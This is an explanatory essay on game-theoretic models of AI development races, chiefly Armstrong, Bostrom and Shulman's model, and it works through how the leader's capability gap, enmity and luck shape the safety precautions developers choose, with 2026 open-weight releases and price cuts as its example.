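# Capability gap versus prize size in formal models of AI races

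## The question and the parts of a race model

A race model of AI development uses game theory to describe two or more developers. Each wants to build the most capable system before the others do, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Economists and philosophers use such models to work out how much safety a developer will give up to finish first, and what would make it give up more or less. The usual starting point is the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

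The second half of 2026 provides an example. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on several leaderboards in August, as Liu (2026) noted in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, had unveiled a rival model, Kimi K3, in July. It then published the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware could run a copy. The weights came out 95 days after the first proprietary model to reach K3's score, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a lag of 64 days by the same measure. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of its Large 4 model the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

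Prices also fell in the same months. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro (a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which developers bill). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher on the index cited in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), with 58 points against 55. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models by 80 and 20 percent on 30 July. Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, and on 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 at 20 percent less than the previous version, according to the price list in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

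It is uncertain how much of this the open releases caused. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI credited its own efficiency gains, and it did not change the price of its strongest model. Axios, in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), added that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. If competition accounts for at least part of the change, the leader now earns less from being ahead and has more developers close behind it.

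These two changes pull the leader's choice about safety in opposite directions. A developer that skips a month of testing accepts a higher chance of disaster in exchange for a better chance of finishing first. If finishing first brings in less money, that trade is worse, and the developer should take more care. But a leader that is a year ahead gains little from the extra month, since it would probably win anyway. For a leader that is two months ahead, the same month might decide the outcome, so a closer race should mean less care. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't weigh them against each other in words alone, so a race model puts them into the same calculation.

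### Leader, laggard, rents and open release

The *leader* is the developer with the most capable system, and a *laggard* is a developer behind it. The *capability gap* (Δ) is the leader's distance ahead of the next contender, in capability or in months. Δ is a single number in a model, but estimates of the actual gap depend a good deal on who is measuring.

Raschka measures the lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached a score to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and partly for that reason puts it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. The gap also varies by subject. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable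 5 in frontend code* that K3 came first in a ranking of code for web interfaces but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90 percent in some cases.

The lag has not shrunk steadily either. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 and 64 for the two Kimi models, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. All these figures compare open models with closed ones, whereas Δ is the gap between the leader and its closest rival, open or closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists closed models in the first four places of its ranking for 1 September. An open release at that date may have brought several developers closer to the leader without changing Δ.

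*Rents* are profits above the competitive return, which a developer earns because its rivals cannot offer an equal product. A laggard's release threatens these rents, which are harder to observe than prices. If a developer charges 10 for a service that costs it 6 to provide, and both the price and the cost fall by 3, customers pay less but the developer's margin remains 4. OpenAI similarly attributed its July price cuts to lower costs. A price cut without a matching fall in costs reduces the margin, though the developer may recover some of the loss by selling more.

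Some evidence suggests that the leaders have kept their advantage with customers so far. Liu cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there over a month were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty task categories. These figures don't show how much of the revenue remains as profit. Open models are also not always cheaper. Outlook Business, in *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*, found that K3's list price was 25% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 50% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 5.

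An *open release* is the publication of a model's weights so that others can run and modify it. It does not necessarily include the training code or details of the data, according to The Business Times in *The AI price war has begun*, so the recipient gets a finished model but not the instructions for building the next one. The licence may also restrict how the model is used. Moonshot restricted the commercial hosting of K3 by large cloud companies, as Xinhua reported in *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Under the licence for K3.1 Pro, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

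Licence terms matter to the race because releasing a model can affect it in two ways. Companies that host the model cheaply can take customers from the leader, which lowers the leader's rents. Developers can also build on the model and so start their own work closer to the frontier, which narrows capability gaps. A licence that keeps the large cloud companies out weakens the first effect but may not change the second.

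Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes one practical reason for a laggard to give such a model away. Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's hardware would allow.

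### What every race model contains

The players are the developers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms, and the main example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three. A player could also be a country, and Fudenberg and Koh think their analysis might apply to the United States and China.

Each player then chooses between speed and safety, and modellers represent this choice in quite different ways. In the simplest version, a developer picks a *safety level* (s), which is the probability that its system causes no disaster, and a higher level slows it down. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm set a speed of development between zero and one, which it can change at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate outside the firms' control. A careful firm in their model slows down to let safety research catch up.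 Gan's labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The share for safety is fixed, and each lab chooses a constant share for capability. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game with a cruder choice, in which two companies each play Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5.

A third part is the rule that decides who wins. In that last game, the company furthest along when the race stops takes the prize, and tied companies split it. The players don't know when the race will end, because it lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each. Gan uses a lottery, in which arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. The *decisiveness* of the contest is how strongly a small advantage raises that chance. Fudenberg and Koh's model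 has no finish line. Each firm earns profits continuously, and those profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

The next part of the model is a developer's payoff for each way the race can end: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a disaster. "A smaller prize" can mean that the winner receives less in absolute terms or that winning is better than losing by a smaller margin, and one can happen without the other.

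Models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. The setback in the Safe and Unsafe game is private, so a company that took too many risks loses everything it earned while its rival keeps its own earnings. Developers therefore have reason to care how careful their rivals are in the first two models but not in the third. None of the three models includes harm to people outside the companies in the developers' payoffs.

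When the race unfolds over time, modellers usually express the danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives about an 11 percent chance of disaster.

### Nash equilibrium in a small example

The last part is a rule for predicting what the players will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. Nearly all race models use the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

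Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, can each be careful or hasty. The winner receives 12 and the loser receives 0, but if the winner causes a disaster, both receive 0. A careful winner never causes a disaster, and a hasty winner causes one a third of the time. If both developers make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, the hasty one wins.

If both are careful, each gets half of 12, or 6, on average. If only A is hasty, A always wins and avoids disaster two times in three, so it averages 8 and B gets 0. If both are hasty, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in two thirds of those cases, so each averages 4. The table lists A's payoff first.

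| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A hasty** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both developers are careful, either can raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching to haste, so this is not an equilibrium. If both are hasty, a developer that alone becomes careful is certain to lose the race, and its payoff falls from 4 to 0. Neither wants to switch, so haste on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the only one. Both developers would prefer the outcome in which both are careful, but neither can bring it about alone.

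The answer changes if a hasty winner causes a disaster in two thirds of cases. A developer that is hasty against a careful rival now gets 4, less than the 6 it would get by staying careful, so it is now an equilibrium for both to be careful. It is still an equilibrium for both to be hasty, because each then gets 2 and would get 0 if it alone became careful. With two equilibria, the calculation no longer gives a single prediction, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. The dividing line is a disaster probability of one half, where being hasty against a careful rival yields exactly 6.

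An equilibrium also depends on the choices the modeller allows. One calculation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) applies the same test to a race of many rounds, but it covers only companies that always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Including a company that starts out Safe and switches to Unsafe when it falls behind would require a separate calculation.

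### What a formal model can establish

A formal model shows what follows from stated assumptions. If each developer pursues its own payoff, the first set of numbers above implies that both will be hasty. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has to find the assumption that is wrong. Perhaps developers dread a disaster for reasons other than lost profit, or perhaps haste improves the odds of winning without making victory certain. The two predictions about the leader's response to an open release can be treated the same way, by finding the assumptions under which each holds.

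The example cannot show how large an effect is in the world, because the 12 and the one third are invented. Far more elaborate models rely on similar inputs. Gan's model covers the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the decisiveness of the contest at whatever value makes the labs choose that share. Gan writes that the numbers "describe a scenario; they are not estimates".

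Such a model can still show how the answer changes when an input changes. The inputs' actual values have to be measured, and nobody has measured the most important one, the chance that a hurried developer causes a disaster.

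## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong and colleagues' model is simple enough that a reader can check every result by hand. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report in October 2013, and a version appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Economists had already studied patent races between firms, and Gan cites such work from 1979 onwards. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues credit the 2013 report with the first formal account of a race to the bottom on the safety of superintelligence.

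### The rules

The model has n teams, each with a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each team's capability is independent of the others'. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's s. The other teams' safety levels don't directly affect this chance, because those teams never finish building an AI.

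Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins with a score of 0.4 to B's 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If B alone cuts its safety to 0.1, its score rises to 0.5, so B wins and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by 1 point, while capabilities can differ by as much as μ points. So μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 10, a team that goes from complete safety to none gains a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team with no precautions beats the strongest possible team with complete safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty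 of making it fully safe.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

Enmity, e, is the ratio of two payoff differences. The numerator is the *prize spread*, a team's payoff from winning safely minus its payoff when a rival wins safely. The denominator is the team's payoff from winning safely minus its payoff from a disaster. If a safe win is worth 100 to a team, a rival's safe win 60 and a disaster −300, the prize spread is 40, the denominator is 400, and e is 0.1. Two firms with no hostility toward each other can still have a high e if the winner takes the whole market.

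This also means that the 0 for a disaster only marks the bottom of a scale. A low e already covers cases where the loss from a disaster exceeds the gain from a safe win, although Roussel and colleagues present these cases as a departure from the 2013 model. In their model a safe winner gets 1, a safe loser gets 1 − W, and both get −C after a disaster, which on the older scale is an enmity of W/(1 + C). With W at 1 and C at 4, e is 0.2. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes nothing either. Bova and colleagues use this property when they tax the winner's prize in their own version, because a factor that the winner and losers share does not affect the choice of safety.

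Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know about each other. They suggest that real teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When no team knows any capability

In this case a team doesn't even know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

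All the teams are in the same position, so the solution is a single safety level s that every team chooses and none wants to change. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase is the same for any number of teams, because adding teams makes a near tie at the top more likely but makes each team less likely to be part of it, and the two effects cancel.

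A team that wins when a rival would otherwise have won gets s instead of (1 − e)s, so it gains es. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. Those make up 1/n of the total, and each now carries an extra risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the two are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1. When μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half if there are two teams and one third if there are three. Safety falls here because each team is less likely to win when there is another rival, and so has less to lose by adding risk, not because a cut in safety becomes more useful.

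### When each team knows only its own capability

Each team can now choose its safety level based on its own capability x, so the solution is a rule that assigns a safety level to each x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team also ends up with a higher score, because otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

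The balance of benefit and cost is the same as before, with one complication. How many rivals a small cut overtakes depends on how tightly the scores are bunched, and that depends on how fast safety rises with capability. If s′ is that rate, the condition for equilibrium simplifies to

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A rule of the form s = kx satisfies it when ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

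again with 1 as the ceiling. For two teams at e = 1, this is half of the team's capability. A team at 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team at 0.2 chooses only 0.1. The weak team was unlikely to win in any case, so it gives up little by adding risk to the few races it would have won.

As enmity e approaches 0, s approaches x, so a team with a capability of 0.3 surprisingly chooses a safety level of about 0.3 even though it barely cares who wins. Every team then devotes nearly all its capability to safety, which leaves all the scores just above zero. A team can therefore overtake many rivals by cutting safety very slightly, so it is still tempted to do so even when the reward for winning is small.

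### When all capabilities are public

Here the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so the calculation starts with the runner-up.

Say the leader chooses a safety level of s. To win, the runner-up has to choose a level below s − Δ, because it must make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its payoff from winning is then at most s − Δ. If it gives up and lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

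s − Δ > s(1 − e), or es > Δ.

The runner-up is better off giving up if s is at most Δ/e. The leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would need a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2. It does better by giving up, which gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for giving up. If the leader chose 0.3, it would still win, but with more risk than necessary.

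*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers this solution as a special case of a more general model and also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the example. At that level the two teams' scores are equal, and the more capable team wins the tie. The leader adds no further precautions because its score would then fall below the runner-up's.

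Teams further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they do not affect the leader once the gap to the runner-up is known. The number of teams matters only because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller when there are more teams. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the capability range for two teams and a quarter for three.

### The total risk of disaster

These safety levels are for particular teams in particular races. To get the total risk, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's chance of causing a disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. They average over the winner's capability when information is private, and over the capability gap between the top two teams when it is public.

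| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Total risk when μ is low | Total risk when μ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0, for μ ≥ en |
| Own capability only | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ], for μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], for μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ], for μ ≥ e |

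The numerator nμ in the private case is n times μ. The 2013 report prints it as μn, which is easy to misread as μ to the power n. Risk has two columns because at high μ some teams reach complete safety and can't go any higher.

The next table gives the total risk for μ = 1, where dropping all precautions is worth as much as the difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

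| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

For instance, with two teams, private information and e = 0.5, the term en − e + 1 is 1.5, and the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56 percent. These percentages are so high because μ is low.

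This leaves the teams themselves worse off. Bova and colleagues calculate a team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead, when each team has the same chance of winning. For two teams with public information, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the expected payoff is about 0.44, compared with 0.75 if both teams committed to complete safety. The small example with careful and hasty developers has the same problem.

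### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, unless the risk is already zero, but not equally. With two teams, halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level with no information. With public information, it doubles the leader's safety level for a given gap, up to the ceiling of 1. With private information, the safety level rises only from x/2 to x/1.5, an increase of a third. That is why private and public information are equally risky in the first two rows of the table, while private information is clearly worse in the last two.

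Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They were less hopeful about changing μ, because the technology largely determines it, but they suggested favouring lines of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. An open release could change both the capability gap Δ and enmity e, and under public information the leader's safety depends on their ratio.

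Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in most of the model. When there is no information, each team has less to lose by adding risk. When capabilities are public, the leader has a smaller gap to work with on average. (If μ is high enough for complete safety in the no-information case, another team may make no difference.)

Private information is the exception, because an extra team has two opposing effects. It makes every team less careful at any given capability, since en − e + 1 grows with n. But the winner is the best of a larger group, so it is less likely to be a weak team, and weak teams take the big risks. At high μ the second effect can outweigh the first. Any team with a capability above en − e + 1 is completely safe, so a disaster is possible only if every team falls below that threshold.

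With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3.0 percent for two teams, 1.6 percent for three and 1.3 percent for five. But at μ = 1, a third team raises the risk from 56 to 63 percent. Adding a third team starts to lower the risk at a μ of about 2.7 when e is 0.5, and at about 5.1 when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues write that at low capability, more teams "will certainly worsen the situation". Their formula doesn't quite support this, because a third team lowers the risk even at low μ if e is below one seventh. For example, with e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 39.4 percent with two teams to 37.5 percent with three. The difference is small, and five teams bring the risk back up to 40.5 percent, so this is a weak argument for adding developers. Armstrong and colleagues see a use for dividing teams only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams could somehow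 forget what they knew about each other.

### Why knowing nothing is safest here

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This result holds for every combination of n, e and μ, apart from ties, and follows from the formulas for safety alone.

With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, the safest team is one with the highest possible capability, μ, and it chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1). Without information, every team chooses μ/(en), which is at least as high because e is never more than 1. Private information therefore never makes a team safer, and it makes every team with capability below μ less safe.

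With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, and the average gap is μ/(n + 1). Average safety is therefore at most μ/[e(n + 1)], which is again below μ/(en). The cap can only lower the average, because it limits how much races with large gaps can offset close ones.

Intuitively, some teams with information learn that they would benefit from cutting corners. A weak team learns that it has little to lose, or two close rivals learn that a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team without information has to choose one safety level for all situations, including those in which it would win comfortably and the extra risk would be pointless.

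But this result holds only on average. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk without information is 50 percent. If capabilities become public and the gap is 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the risk falls to 30 percent. The gap exceeds 0.5 in a quarter of all races, and in those races making capabilities public lowers the risk. In the other three quarters, it leaves the risk unchanged or raises it.

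Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the inputs. At e = 1, the two are equally risky when μ is at most 1, and public information is riskier when μ is greater than 1. With two teams and μ = 10, for example, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. With private information, the risk is high only if both teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. With public information, the teams only need to be close in capability, which can happen even when both are strong. As μ grows, risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/μⁿ with private information but only 1/μ with public information.

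At lower enmity, whether public or private information is safer depends on μ. For two teams with e = 0.5, public information is safer while μ is below about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. More generally, if μ is at least 1 + e, public information is worse when μ exceeds [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e) cubed, but the 2013 formulas give (1 + e) squared.

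The no-information case offers little guidance for policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what states could know, since a real state probably has some idea of how to build the technology. Secrecy would at most move teams from public to private information, which can raise or lower the risk even in this model. The cases also compare differently in later models where luck plays a part in the race.

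### What the model leaves out

Each team picks a safety level once and keeps it, so a leader can't slow down near the end and a laggard can't become reckless after falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues mention a step-by-step version as a possible refinement. Roussel and colleagues, whose model has the same limitation, expect that in such a version a state would pause for as long as the extra safety was worth more than getting ahead of its opponent. The limitation matters especially for the leader, because a lead in months is mostly useful as time to spend later.

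The teams also learn nothing during the race. Each knows exactly how much risk goes with each safety level, and no near misses prompt it to take more care. Safety research doesn't advance during the race either, whereas it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The model also leaves out effort. It takes each team's capability as given, and precautions slow a team down but cost no money. The size of the prize therefore can't affect how much teams invest or how many compete. For example, the model can't represent a developer buying fewer chips because of lower profits.

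The model gives all teams the same enmity towards each other, so it doesn't show whose prize has to shrink for the leader to take more care in the public case. The condition Δ/e came entirely from the runner-up's choice between overtaking and giving up. If two teams had different enmities, the runner-up's would set the leader's safety level, and the leader's own would have no effect. A leader with less to gain from winning would still choose the highest safety level that kept it in front, and that level would be the same. It would take more care only if the runner-up had less to gain.

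The race also ends when one team wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues point out that a losing state might still develop its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyze a version where the loser's precautions also matter. In the no-information case with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, their formula lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 if both teams contribute equally to the danger and the higher score always wins. Each team then controls only part of the risk it would face as the winner, so it has less reason to take precautions.

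Finally, the model assumes that the highest score wins for certain, so under public information the leader always wins. If two teams have exactly the same capability, Δ is 0 and so is the winner's safety level, whatever the enmity. Even teams that hardly care which of them wins would keep cutting safety until disaster was certain, because the smallest cut turns a tie into a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption about how well states understand research, and they replace it with a contest in which the better performer is only more likely to win. A tiny cut in safety then improves a team's odds only slightly, and equally capable teams keep some of their precautions.

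## How the size of the lead changes risk-taking

When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, the leader always wins, with a safety level of Δ/e. A real leader could lose, because a training run may fail or a rival may find a better method. When the leader can lose, a larger lead still tends to make it more careful. But the laggard sometimes wins, so its precautions also affect the total risk, and a larger lead can make the laggard more reckless.

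### A contest with luck

Economists often add luck to a race with a *logistic contest*. If both developers take the same precautions, the leader wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function and σ measures uncertainty about who will win. Two equal developers each win half the time. A leader ahead by exactly σ wins 73 percent of the time, and one ahead by 3σ wins 95 percent. A small σ means a decisive contest, and as σ approaches zero the leader wins for certain, as in the 2013 model.

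Suppose the leader skips a precaution and moves ahead by a further small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε times the slope of p, which is

dp/dΔ = (1/σ) × exp(−Δ/σ)/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]² = p(1 − p)/σ.

The last step works because 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)] is p and exp(−Δ/σ)/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)] is 1 − p. If disasters are rare enough to ignore for the moment, each extra win replaces a rival's safe win with the leader's own, which is worth the prize spread. So the marginal gain from speed is

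prize spread × p(1 − p)/σ.

With a prize spread of 40 and a σ of 0.1, a speed-up of 0.01 is worth 1 to a developer level with its rival, but only 0.18 to a developer with a lead of 0.3.

The gain is largest at parity and hardly changes near it, because p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², and the squared term is tiny when p is close to 1/2.

| Lead, as a multiple of σ | Leader's chance of winning | p(1 − p) | Gain from speed, relative to parity |
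|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.21 | 84% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | 4% |

The leader's gain from speed rises about ninefold when a rival narrows the gap from 4.6σ to 2.2σ, but only about 4 percent when the rival narrows it from 0.4σ to zero.

Uncertainty has a less regular effect. At parity, the gain is the prize spread divided by 4σ, so more luck always weakens the incentive to hurry. For a leader ahead by 0.2, the gain per unit of prize spread is 0.35 when σ is 0.05, 1.05 when σ is 0.1 and 0.48 when σ is 0.5. This leader is almost certain to win anyway when luck matters very little, and a bit more speed makes little difference to its chances when luck matters a great deal.

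### Why the leader and the laggard respond differently

The marginal gain from speed is the same for both developers, because whatever one adds to its chance of winning, the other loses. The expected harm from speed differs, because in the 2013 model a developer's haste causes a disaster only if that developer wins, which happens with probability p for the leader and 1 − p for the laggard. Dividing the gain by that probability gives (1 − p)/σ for the leader and p/σ for the laggard, each multiplied by the prize spread.

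When the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, the laggard gains nine times as much as the leader for the same expected loss. A wider gap therefore makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful.

This also limits what follows from the gain being nearly flat around parity. If a developer suffers the harm from haste whether or not it wins, for instance because an accident could happen during development, its incentive to rush depends only on the gain, and a small change in the lead has little effect in a close race. If it suffers the harm only when it wins, the leader's incentive depends on 1 − p, where p is its chance of winning. As p rises from 50 to 60 percent, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a drop of 20 percent, while the gain falls by only 4 percent.

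We can see how this affects the total risk by putting the logistic contest into the 2013 model with two teams, public capabilities and an enmity of 1. A team that wins instead of its rival gains s, the chance that its own win is safe. If p is the leader's chance of winning after both teams have given up speed for safety, the leader's marginal gain from speed is sp(1 − p)/σ and its marginal loss is p. These are equal at the equilibrium, so the leader's safety level is σ/(1 − p) and, by the same reasoning, the laggard's is σ/p. The results for σ = 0.1 are as follows.

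| Capability gap Δ | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Risk without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 86% | 35% | 20% |

Luck makes a close race safer but a lopsided one more dangerous, because in a lopsided race the laggard sometimes wins after taking almost no precautions. Risk still falls as the gap widens, though slowly at first. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.2 lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while widening it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it by 23.

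### When the only choices are to pause or race

Roussel and colleagues use the same contest to ask when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their capability gap combines computing power, research progress and national income. The payoffs again depend on the *winner's advantage* W, which is at most 1, and on the cost C of losing control of the system. Technological uncertainty is σ. The paper is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

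A state in this model either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. A state that races while its rival pauses therefore gains 0.15 in effective capability and accepts a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, which the preprint calls Safe Harmony.
- Both states race, which it calls Preemption.
- The states face a coordination problem, called Trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.
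- Only the laggard races, which it calls Subversion.

Two comparisons mark the boundaries between these outcomes. The laggard is willing to pause alongside a pausing leader if the cost of disaster outweighs its improved chance of winning. With σ at 0.1, the preprint's formula for this condition becomes

1 + C ≥ 5.18 × W × p.

The leader is willing to pause even against a racing laggard if

1 + C ≥ 19.7 × W × (1 − p).

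In both formulas, p is the leader's chance of winning when the two states make the same choice. A wider gap raises p, so the laggard must fear disaster more before it will pause, while the leader will pause with less fear. The next table applies these conditions with W = 1 and lists the values of C that lead to each outcome.

| Capability gap Δ | Both race | Coordination problem | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
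|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

If two states consider a loss of control twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), they face a coordination problem at parity. The chance of disaster is zero if they trust each other and 15 percent if they don't. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard would race even if the leader paused, which makes the leader race too, so the chance is 15 percent whether or not they trust each other. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races but wins only 38 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster to 5.7 percent. At a gap of 0.3, the chance falls to 2.7 percent.

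In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, states at parity may race over the widest range of C, because the coordination problem covers so much of it. But the range in which they are sure to race is widest at a gap of about 0.13, just under the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. At that gap, the laggard can still overtake a leader that pauses, and it has less to lose than it would at parity. Roussel and colleagues describe the pattern more simply, writing that mutual racing dominates when the two states are close to parity.

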